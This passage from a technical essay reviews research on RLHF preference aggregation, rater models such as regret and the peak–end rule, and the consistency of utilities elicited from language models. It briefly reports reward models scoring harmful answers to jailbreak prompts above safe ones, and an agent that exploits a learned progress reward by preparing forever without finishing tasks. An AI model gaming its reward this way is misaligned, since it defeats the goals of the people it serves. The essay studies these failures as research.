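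The rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60 falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Except for some unusual distributions, Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this fails. A college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the rest, including it raises average utility by 1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the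 order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. But they don't assume that average utility is always the better target, since following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes giving each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a random draw from A's range exceeds one from B's. A wide range is a sign to the developer that a hidden difference may be affecting the choices. The paper tests the method on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which judged helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness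 data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

They then tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when they used its average utility, but only 13% when they used the lowest 1% of each response's range. Accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from caution about disagreement. If the same method were applied to disagreement between people instead of criteria, the few who liked a response least would decide its score. That is a way to protect minorities, but it does not add up people's utilities.

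### Majorities and unanimous preferences

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. One of them, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority's choices on every pair form a single ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. In the example with three responses, 60% prefer A to B, everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to C, so the scores should rank A first. Bradley–Terry training violates the axiom because it ranks B first.

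Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If the 40 prefer B by 10 and the 60 prefer A by 1, B has the highest total utility, and someone who accepts Harsanyi's conclusion and these units has no reason to want the axiom. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Training then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which puts A first. Replacing the votes can therefore change whether A or B ranks first.

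The other axiom, Pareto optimality, is harder to give up because it is close to a premise of Harsanyi's argument. It says that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. Borda count satisfies this axiom, but reward models can violate it because they calculate scores from features of the responses instead of scoring each response separately. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features.

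This goes wrong, for example, when two thirds of raters value detail and warmth equally, while the rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility for two thirds | Utility for one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.41 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.42 |

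The raters compare only the first three responses, and the two groups rank them in opposite orders. Every win rate is two thirds, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The amounts of detail are evenly spaced too, so training gives detail a weight of 0.47 and warmth a weight of zero. The fourth response is slightly better than the third for everybody, but it gets a lower score. Ge and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even when the unanimous comparison is in the training data and every rater has ranked every response. Their result covers a wide family of training losses, including Bradley–Terry.

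They propose a rule, *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, that satisfies both axioms. It gives each response a point for every other response it beats by majority vote. It then considers only the responses that some weighting of the features can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, puts the one with the most points first, and fills the remaining places in the same way. The rule requires solving only a manageable number of standard optimisation problems, but it replaces the training loss that developers use. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm. It breaks the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry training with the same kind of reward model, including on real data, but it doesn't eliminate violations.

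Making the reward model more flexible doesn't fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with limits on their weights. They liken the problem to dividing a limited budget, where common comparisons and those between very different responses have the most influence. For weighted sums, they show that the original loss satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences are equally large, though majority consistency can still fail. They also think Pareto optimality matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness, because a large group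 of raters will seldom be unanimous.

### How much average utility pooling loses

Even if no method can always find the response with the highest average utility, the loss might be small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses A over B with a probability given by the logistic function of s[u(A) − u(B)], where s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility.

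When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below s/2. Suppose s = 10 and 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special response and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons, as does every other response. The data therefore can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

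RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable loss. Without a limit on drift from the earlier model, its distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most of the order of s². Gölz and colleagues found that with a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially. If most comparisons involve one very common response, c, the scores of two rarer responses, a and b, mostly reflect how they do against c. Then b can score higher than a because a tiny minority loves it, even though a has a far higher average utility. This does no harm if the model can learn to give c, the best of the three, but if the limit on drift keeps it away from c, it learns to give b.

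An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the s/2 bound in the limit of large s. Instead of using scores, it searches for a model whose responses win on average at least half the time against those of any rival model within the same drift limit. It also handles cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by giving each response some of the time.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the earlier model gives. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. Let B be the largest gap between the log probabilities of a response in the two distributions. For example, B is at most about 3 if no response is more than 20 times as likely in one distribution as in the other. For a representative range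 of drift penalties, the distortion is about s × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times s, which is the best possible apart from the constant. They therefore conclude that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. Developers can keep the mismatch small by having raters compare responses from the model to be trained.

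This is a real defence of RLHF, but it assumes a way of comparing different people's utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem left open. The analysis puts everyone's utilities on one scale from 0 to 1 and gives everyone the same s. But a careful rater's choices are less noisy than a hurried rater's, so the careful rater's preferences will look stronger.

Asking each person more than once would supply some of the missing information. If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent or they may strongly disagree. Repeating the question helps to distinguish these cases, because only indifferent people will often contradict themselves. Halpern and colleagues report that, in models where utility is a weighted sum of features, two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions to identify how preferences vary across the population. A developer could then maximise average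 utility or a more egalitarian measure, such as the product of people's utilities.

### Objectives that discount the future differently

Adding utilities across people also interacts with adding them over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that adds its totals on two objectives, work and play. Each day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, with a daily discount factor of 0.9.

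| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Harsanyi's theorem makes the agent's overall value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, both today and tomorrow. Each objective multiplies its value from tomorrow onwards by its own discount, γ₁ or γ₂. If the agent is to rank future plans the same way today as tomorrow, it needs a single discount γ such that

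w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ = γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

for all the values that the future might have. This is possible only if both discounts equal γ. So fixed weights and Markov rewards can't consistently combine objectives with different discounts, even though each objective has a Markov reward of its own.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working, as planned. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, not its whole history.

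But the agent then follows the first day's preferences for ever, which is hard to defend if the people it serves change or later generations replace them. Pitis suggests moving the weights part of the way back towards current preferences at each step, which gives up a little consistency. Using Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If two people favour a plan only because they expect different results, their agreement is a poor reason to carry it out.

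### Populations of different sizes

All the sums so far have been over a fixed group of people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems may also influence who exists, for example by helping to allocate medical resources. There, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all of several attractive principles. The simplest of these theorems involves a cycle like this one:

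| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| W: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| X: the same people at 101, and a million more at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 |
| Y: 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |
| Z: 1,001,000 people at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 |

X is at least as good as W, because everyone in W gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Y is at least as good as X, because everyone in Y is equally well off and, if the added group is large enough, this equality outweighs the loss to the few at the top. Z is better than Y, because everyone in it is better off. So Z is better than W. But by the last principle, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If W is that very happy population, it is at least as good as Z, which contradicts the claim that Z is better than W.

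If we add up welfare, Z ranks highest, which breaks the last principle. Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging welfare breaks the first principle, because it ranks X far below W. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, as Eckersley points out, because people who hold all four principles will give comparisons that no set of scores can fit.

Eckersley proposes that AI systems use uncertain objectives for such decisions. The system could leave some pairs unranked, as with the preferential gaps that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend, or it could assign probabilities to different rankings. Leaving one comparison open isn't enough, because if the system is unsure only about W and Z, the other three comparisons still imply that Z is better. Eckersley proves that in any cycle of this kind the system must leave at least two of the principles uncertain.

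The theorem allows someone to add up welfare consistently if they accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as some philosophers do. Eckersley objects that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much. But an uncertain system still has to choose what to do. It could ask a person, search for a better option, choose at random or do nothing, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can also affect who lives, for example when the decision is how to divide a hospital's budget.

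## Whether people's feedback reflects a sum of rewards

Developers who want a system to add up rewards over time usually learn those rewards from people who compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Christiano and colleagues did this by putting the total reward within each segment, Σr, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σr(B) − Σr(A)))

The total is called the partial return because it leaves out whatever happens before and after the segment. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that this requires raters to assess each step independently and then perform "an accurate unweighted sum". If they do something else, the fitted rewards may be wrong even when the raters' goals are sums of rewards.

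### Counting what comes next

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of 50 for reaching a customer and −1 for every move. It starts six moves away, so the highest return it can get is 44. One segment shows it making two moves towards the customer. Another shows it making two moves away and picking up two coins worth 1 each, which then disappear. The partial return is −2 for the first segment and 0 for the second, so the formula predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the second. But most people would probably prefer the segment in which the van gets closer to the customer.

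*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox and colleagues, proposes that raters judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest total reward the van can still earn from position s. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − [Σr + V(end)]

| Segment | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
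| Two moves towards the customer | −2 | 46 | 44 − 44 = 0 |
| Two moves away, collecting two coins | 0 | 42 | 44 − 42 = 2 |

In the regret model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's, so the model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the first segment.

In both models, rewards add up over the whole trajectory. The models differ in which rewards a rater counts when shown only a segment of it. If two segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the task involves no randomness, the models make identical predictions.

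When chance plays a part, regret compares the average result of each action with that of the best action, so it ignores luck. Buying a bad lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins. In the earlier choice between a safe action and an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, raters who judge by regret prefer the risky action exactly when the possible win is above 10, even in a clip where it loses. So we can learn from their answers whether the risk is worth taking, which we can't learn from judgements of partial return, even error-free ones. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best policies.

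Comparing equally long segments by partial return also doesn't determine whether it is good for a task to last longer. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But it changes the van's reward for each move from −1 to +1, so the best policy is to drive around forever.

### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these rewards as amounts of money, played some rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded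 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep, leaving 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The average penalty, calculated as for reward models, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing 50–50 every time. The advantage is clear, but neither model predicts well. The typical probability given to the actual answer was about 56% for regret and 54% for partial return. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, which makes the models easier to tell apart but probably exaggerates how often the choice of model matters.

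A third model fitted weights to the data for the value of the starting position, the rewards within the segment and the value of the final position. The weights would be 0, 1 and 0 under partial return, and −1, 1 and 1 under regret. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. So participants gave the van's prospects at the end of a segment almost as much weight as the rewards it collected along the way, and gave its prospects at the start about half as much weight, with a negative sign.

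Knox and colleagues then used each model to infer rewards from the comparisons and calculated the best way to drive under those rewards. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. The results for partial return depended on a second batch of comparisons. With only the first batch, it led to driving worse than random, so the researchers collected more comparisons designed to help it, including segments that finish early and so show whether an extra move is good or bad.

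The participants had been told the rewards, so the experiment shows how people use a known sum to judge fragments, but it can't show whether their own values form a sum.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best available behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. In their model, a rater scores a segment by its bootstrapped return,

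Σr + V(end)

where V is now the rater's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong.

They illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One segment has a total reward of −1 and ends at the left edge. The other has a total reward of −2 and moves towards the treasure. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the second segment. A rater who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, may prefer the first. If a developer who knows the true map fits the regret model to the mistaken rater's choices, the model can fit them only by assigning a large reward to moving left. The bootstrapped model can fit them by assigning a high V to the left edge, and still place the reward on the treasure.

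The data can separate rewards from beliefs about what happens later because V cancels when both segments end in the same place. If a rater compares a brick road and a plain road to the same square, beliefs about what happens after that square add equally to both scores, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Once these rewards are known, the beliefs can be inferred from comparisons between segments with different endings.

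Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that a reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following it, and that the starting point has no lasting effect on that imagined future. Under these axioms, if a set of rewards and estimates fits all of the person's comparisons, its rewards rank whole futures correctly. The first axiom assumes the additive structure that Bowling and colleagues derived from more basic conditions, so the theorem separates goals from beliefs only for people whose goals have that structure.

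The evidence that the method works in practice comes from simulations. Two simulated raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same rewards from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when the segments in each pair ended in the same square, and slower when the raters cared more about the future.

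Using the more general model carries little risk of bias, because it covers raters who ignore the future by setting V to zero everywhere. Fitting partial return when people choose by bootstrapped return can cause serious errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that if a developer does this with comparisons of single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its value to the person plus a constant. Something that is useful only as a means is then rewarded as an end.

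For example, suppose an agent waits 100 steps on average for a job to come up, gets a reward of −1 for preparing and 100 for finishing it, and then waits again. It gets 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Raters like seeing the agent prepare because a finished job usually follows, so training assigns preparation a reward of 5 instead of −1. If the agent can keep preparing indefinitely, its learned reward for doing so is 5 per step, against about 1.03 for finishing jobs. It therefore prepares forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues show that in environments of this kind, even a slight confusion of means and ends is enough to cause this failure.

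Rewarding progress can also help an agent learn. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks human feedback trained an agent better than the true reward did, and suggested that people's judgements may guide the agent more usefully along the way. The danger arises when the agent can collect the reward for progress repeatedly without finishing the task.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

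If raters don't judge the way an algorithm assumes, a developer can also try to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The first showed raters each segment's partial return or regret. The second taught raters to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. A follow-up gave the same lessons but then asked for judgements about a different game, set in space. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

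The table gives the share of judgements that matched the intended rule, with and without each change.

| Change | Intended rule | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lessons | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lessons | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lessons, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
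| Lessons, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The column without any change supports the earlier experiment, because in all four comparisons people's ordinary judgements matched regret more often than partial return. It also helps explain why the regret interventions had smaller effects in most cases, since people were already close to that rule.

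Displaying the quantity worked well, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which the developer is trying to find out. Developers can use the lessons and the new questions in practice, but the evidence for them is weaker. Those experiments had only nine or ten raters per group, and the significance tests treat hundreds of judgements from the same few people as separate observations. In the main experiment with lessons, the researchers also excluded nine of the 19 people taught partial return and nine of the 19 in the control group, but only one of the 11 taught regret.

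In most cases, rewards learned from the influenced judgements led to near-optimal driving more often. The exception was the group taught partial return, whose judgements followed the rule much more closely than the control group's but produced rewards that performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of determining the reward for an extra step from partial-return judgements. Training raters to follow a model more closely doesn't help if judgements that fit the model leave out important information.

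Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their rewards without changing the rewards themselves. This is a fair description of clarifying a question. Raters who are asked "Which path do you prefer?" aren't told whether to count what happens after the clip, so two people with the same goals can answer differently. Telling them what to count removes that difference.

That description is less convincing when people are taught a rule they don't accept. When the researchers asked raters how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. A rater who follows the partial-return rule is reporting a calculation. Because the rater was told to add up rewards, the answer isn't evidence that their preferences are additive. It can still be useful if the developer treats it as information about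 the rewards within the clip and asks about the rest separately.

Training raters could even hide preferences that aren't additive. Someone who wants an assistant to keep its promises may judge the same action differently depending on what the assistant said earlier. If this rater is taught to score each step separately and add up the scores, their comparisons will fit a sum of rewards better, but the system trained on them will give less weight to keeping promises. The experiments couldn't detect this failure because they measured success against an additive reward supplied by the researchers. A better test would be to have the same people compare complete results of the trained systems before receiving any lessons.

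### Remembered experiences

A more basic departure from adding appears even when people have lived through the whole experience. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked people to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most of them but clearly less so. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

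A sum of momentary discomfort can't explain this choice. If the discomfort is 8 per second at 14°C and falls steadily to 6 as the water warms to 15°C, the short trial adds up to 480 and the long one to 690. Discounting later moments doesn't help, because the extra 30 seconds can only make the total worse. But if people follow the peak–end rule and judge each trial by the average of its worst moment and its last, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7, so the long one seems milder. The small effect of an experience's length on how people judge it afterwards is called duration neglect.

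Expectations about the future explained the judgements about the van, but they don't explain the cold-water result. A van's final position affects what it can do next, whereas both cold-water trials end with the hand out of the water. The effects of expectation and memory can still look alike in training data, because both lead raters to give extra weight to how a segment ends. Showing raters the rest of the task would remove the need to guess about the future, but it wouldn't remove the effect of memory.

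The effect also appears outside cold-water experiments. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had people rate their feelings continuously while watching short, plotless film clips. As *From Experience to Memory* (2019) recounts, a weighted average of the peak and the end best predicted their overall ratings afterwards. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports a similar pattern for a demanding mental task. The peak, end and average of people's ratings during the task each predicted how much effort and discomfort they remembered, but the total didn't.

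The rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that the influence of peaks and ends fades between three and seven weeks after the event and is weaker for less intense experiences. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted their ratings, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Raters usually judge clips within seconds, before the effect has time to fade. But watching a simulated robot is much less intense than the pain in the classic experiments, so the effect may be smaller.

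The finding about days is also compatible with adding. Days are equally long, so ranking them by average feeling gives the same order as ranking them by total feeling. The same is true of video clips of equal length, so a developer who uses only such clips can't tell whether raters add or average. The difference matters when the system performs tasks of different lengths, because a sum, unlike an average, can reward it for prolonging a pleasant task.

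### Errors or values

People who defend summing rewards can reply that the cold-water choice is a mistake. Fredrickson and Kahneman wrote that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, a rule they said has "the force of a logical principle". On this view, people care about every painful second but remember the pain inaccurately. Their choice is then evidence about their memory, and a developer should correct for the memory error and add up the momentary rewards.

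I find this persuasive for the cold-water trial, where it is hard to see what the extra pain is good for, except perhaps a better memory. Someone might reasonably accept 30 seconds of mild pain to remember a medical procedure as less awful, especially if they would otherwise avoid the next one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) considers the ethics of lengthening procedures for this kind of reason. But someone who thinks feedback reflects a sum of rewards can count the memory as part of the outcome, and the total may then favour the longer procedure.

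Faulty memory is a less convincing explanation when people value the order of events for its own sake. Many would rather have a career that improves than one that declines, even if the good and bad years are the same, and they may still prefer it when both careers are written out and they don't have to rely on memory.

Engineers can fit judgements of either kind. *Preference Transformer* (2023) predicts choices from a weighted sum of rewards. A network learns the weight of each moment, and the reward for a moment can depend on what came before. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the peak–end rule to interpret the moment when a person steps in to correct a machine. One of its two hypotheses is that the machine's behaviour seemed best at some earlier point and then got worse until the person intervened.

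A good fit doesn't show what the system should maximise. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that learning from such judgements is the same mathematical problem whether the dependence on the past is a bias or part of what the person really wants. But if peak–end judgements are errors, a system that schedules treatment should minimise total pain and stop as soon as it can, whereas if they express what patients want, it should sometimes add a milder half-minute at the end. The developer could find out which is true by showing patients both options in full, including how long each one hurts and how they are likely to remember it, and asking them again.

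## Whether utilities inferred by language models are consistent and additive

A developer can give a language model a short description of what a person wants and have it estimate the person's utilities, rather than asking the person hundreds of questions. These estimates are wrong if the person would disagree with them. Some researchers instead ask language models which outcomes the models themselves prefer, and fit a utility function to the answers. The researchers have no person to check these answers against, so they can only check whether the answers are consistent with one another and with what the model does.

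### Estimating what a person would pay

In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested estimates of the first kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave language models a sentence or two from an imaginary customer, such as "Keeping the trip short is my main priority", then asked two types of question. An item question asks for the most this customer would pay for, say, a particular flight. An offer question describes two flights with their prices and asks how many dollars to add to the second price to make the customer indifferent between them. The answer is negative if the second flight would have to become cheaper.

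Both answers are in dollars, so they ought to fit together. Ford and colleagues assume that utility falls one for one with price:

u(offer) = u(item) − price

Suppose a model gives these answers to the item questions:

| Flight | Listed price | Most the customer would pay | Utility of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $200 | $250 | $50 |
| Fast | $260 | $340 | $80 |

The fast flight is the better offer by $30, so the model should answer the offer question with +$30. A second test uses only offer questions. We add a third flight of medium length and ask how much better it is than the slow one, then how much better the fast one is than the medium one. If the answers are $20 and $10, their sum, $30, should equal the direct answer. The same holds for any path from one offer to another, because the utility of each offer in between is added once and subtracted once.

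The experiment covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three customer descriptions for each. Ford and colleagues asked six models each of 240 offer questions and 60 item questions 15 times, in separate conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. For each model and customer, the researchers averaged the 15 answers to each question and looked for the utility function that came closest to all the averages, allowing each item to have any value.

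Even the best function did not fit the answers exactly. For five of the models, the errors were too large to be chance for all nine customers, and for Qwen they were too large for four. The typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. The hotel errors were much larger partly because of the design. With only three hotel rooms, the function had three adjustable values to fit 23 answers, while for the 19 flights it had 19 values to fit 38. A function with more adjustable values can fit inconsistent answers more closely.

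The sum along a path differed from the direct answer by more than chance in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, depending on the model. The difference between two item answers was inconsistent with the offer answer in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons. A model with lower percentages isn't necessarily more consistent. Qwen had the lowest rate on both tests but the largest discrepancy on hotels, so its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes inconsistency harder to detect. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the item comparisons, the model clearly favoured different offers under the two types of question, so an assistant could book a different flight depending on which type its developer chose.

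The gap between the sum and the direct answer was larger for longer paths. In a small extra test with four paths, it averaged 0.5–8.3% of the price when the path had two steps and 10.5–36.2% when it had 16. A developer who builds a utility function by adding many small estimated improvements would also be adding up these errors.

A reasonable customer could also fail these tests, because they assume that the customer's budget is not a binding limit, as Ford and colleagues acknowledge. If the customer in the table had only $300 to spend, the most they would pay for the fast flight would be $300, not $340. The item answers would then make the fast flight $10 worse than the slow one, although the customer would still choose it and would accept a price rise of up to $30. One of the apartment descriptions mentions staying within a reasonable budget, so a model that applied that limit could have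 looked inconsistent. Ford and colleagues also did not test human subjects, whose answers about what they would pay are known to depend on the wording of the question. It is still open whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

The experiment tests whether a dollar in one answer is worth the same as a dollar in another, not whether utility is additive over features. It treats each flight or room as a single item with a single value. The shopper who wants a pair of shoes would pass, because going from no shoes to a left shoe adds 0, going from a left shoe to the pair adds 10, and the direct difference between no shoes and the pair is 10.

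Reusens and colleagues (2026), whose work Ford and colleagues describe, assume additivity over features. They had language models choose between pairs of hotel rooms at varying prices, and fitted a model in which a room's score is the sum of amounts for its attributes and its price. If a view adds 0.6 to the score and each dollar subtracts 0.02, the view is worth 0.6 / 0.02 = $30. The noise scale divides both numbers, so it cancels in the ratio and leaves a value in dollars. But the model assigns a view the same $30 value in a hostel as in a penthouse. Testing whether the choices have that structure would require fitting a second model with interactions between the attributes and checking whether it predicts the choices better.

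### Fitting a utility function to a model's own choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for language models' own preferences across a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

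Their fitting method is a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses x 92% of the time. If both are 1, it chooses x only 76% of the time. The noise can therefore differ between outcomes, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow, though the overall unit still comes from noise.

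The fit was better for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Circular preferences also became rarer, with a probability below 1% in the largest models.

Some answers depended on the order of the options. A model might choose option A whichever outcome was listed there, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split. The revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models express indifference this way when forced to choose. That seems plausible, but a model might do the same when it treats two outcomes as incomparable, and the fitted function would give them equal utilities either way. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, like the extra $100 for staying in a democracy, would help distinguish indifference from incomparability.

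### Tests of expected utility

Mazeika and colleagues also put lotteries among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. If receiving nothing has a utility of −1 and receiving $100 has a utility of 0.4, the lottery's utility should be −0.3. The error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.91 between error and capability. When models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, the correlation was −0.77 in the first version of the paper and −0.68 in the revised version. These correlations describe a trend across models and don't show how close even the best model came to averaging correctly.

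Ordinary reward modelling assumes that differences in utility estimated from noisy choices also predict choices between gambles. The lottery test checks this assumption, so its result is evidence about expected utility and, for these outcomes, some evidence that choice frequencies measure differences in utility.

The researchers ran a similar test with two-step stories. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out. The utility of "Bob works hard" should then be 0.7 times the utility of the promotion plus 0.3 times the utility of burning out. More capable models came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

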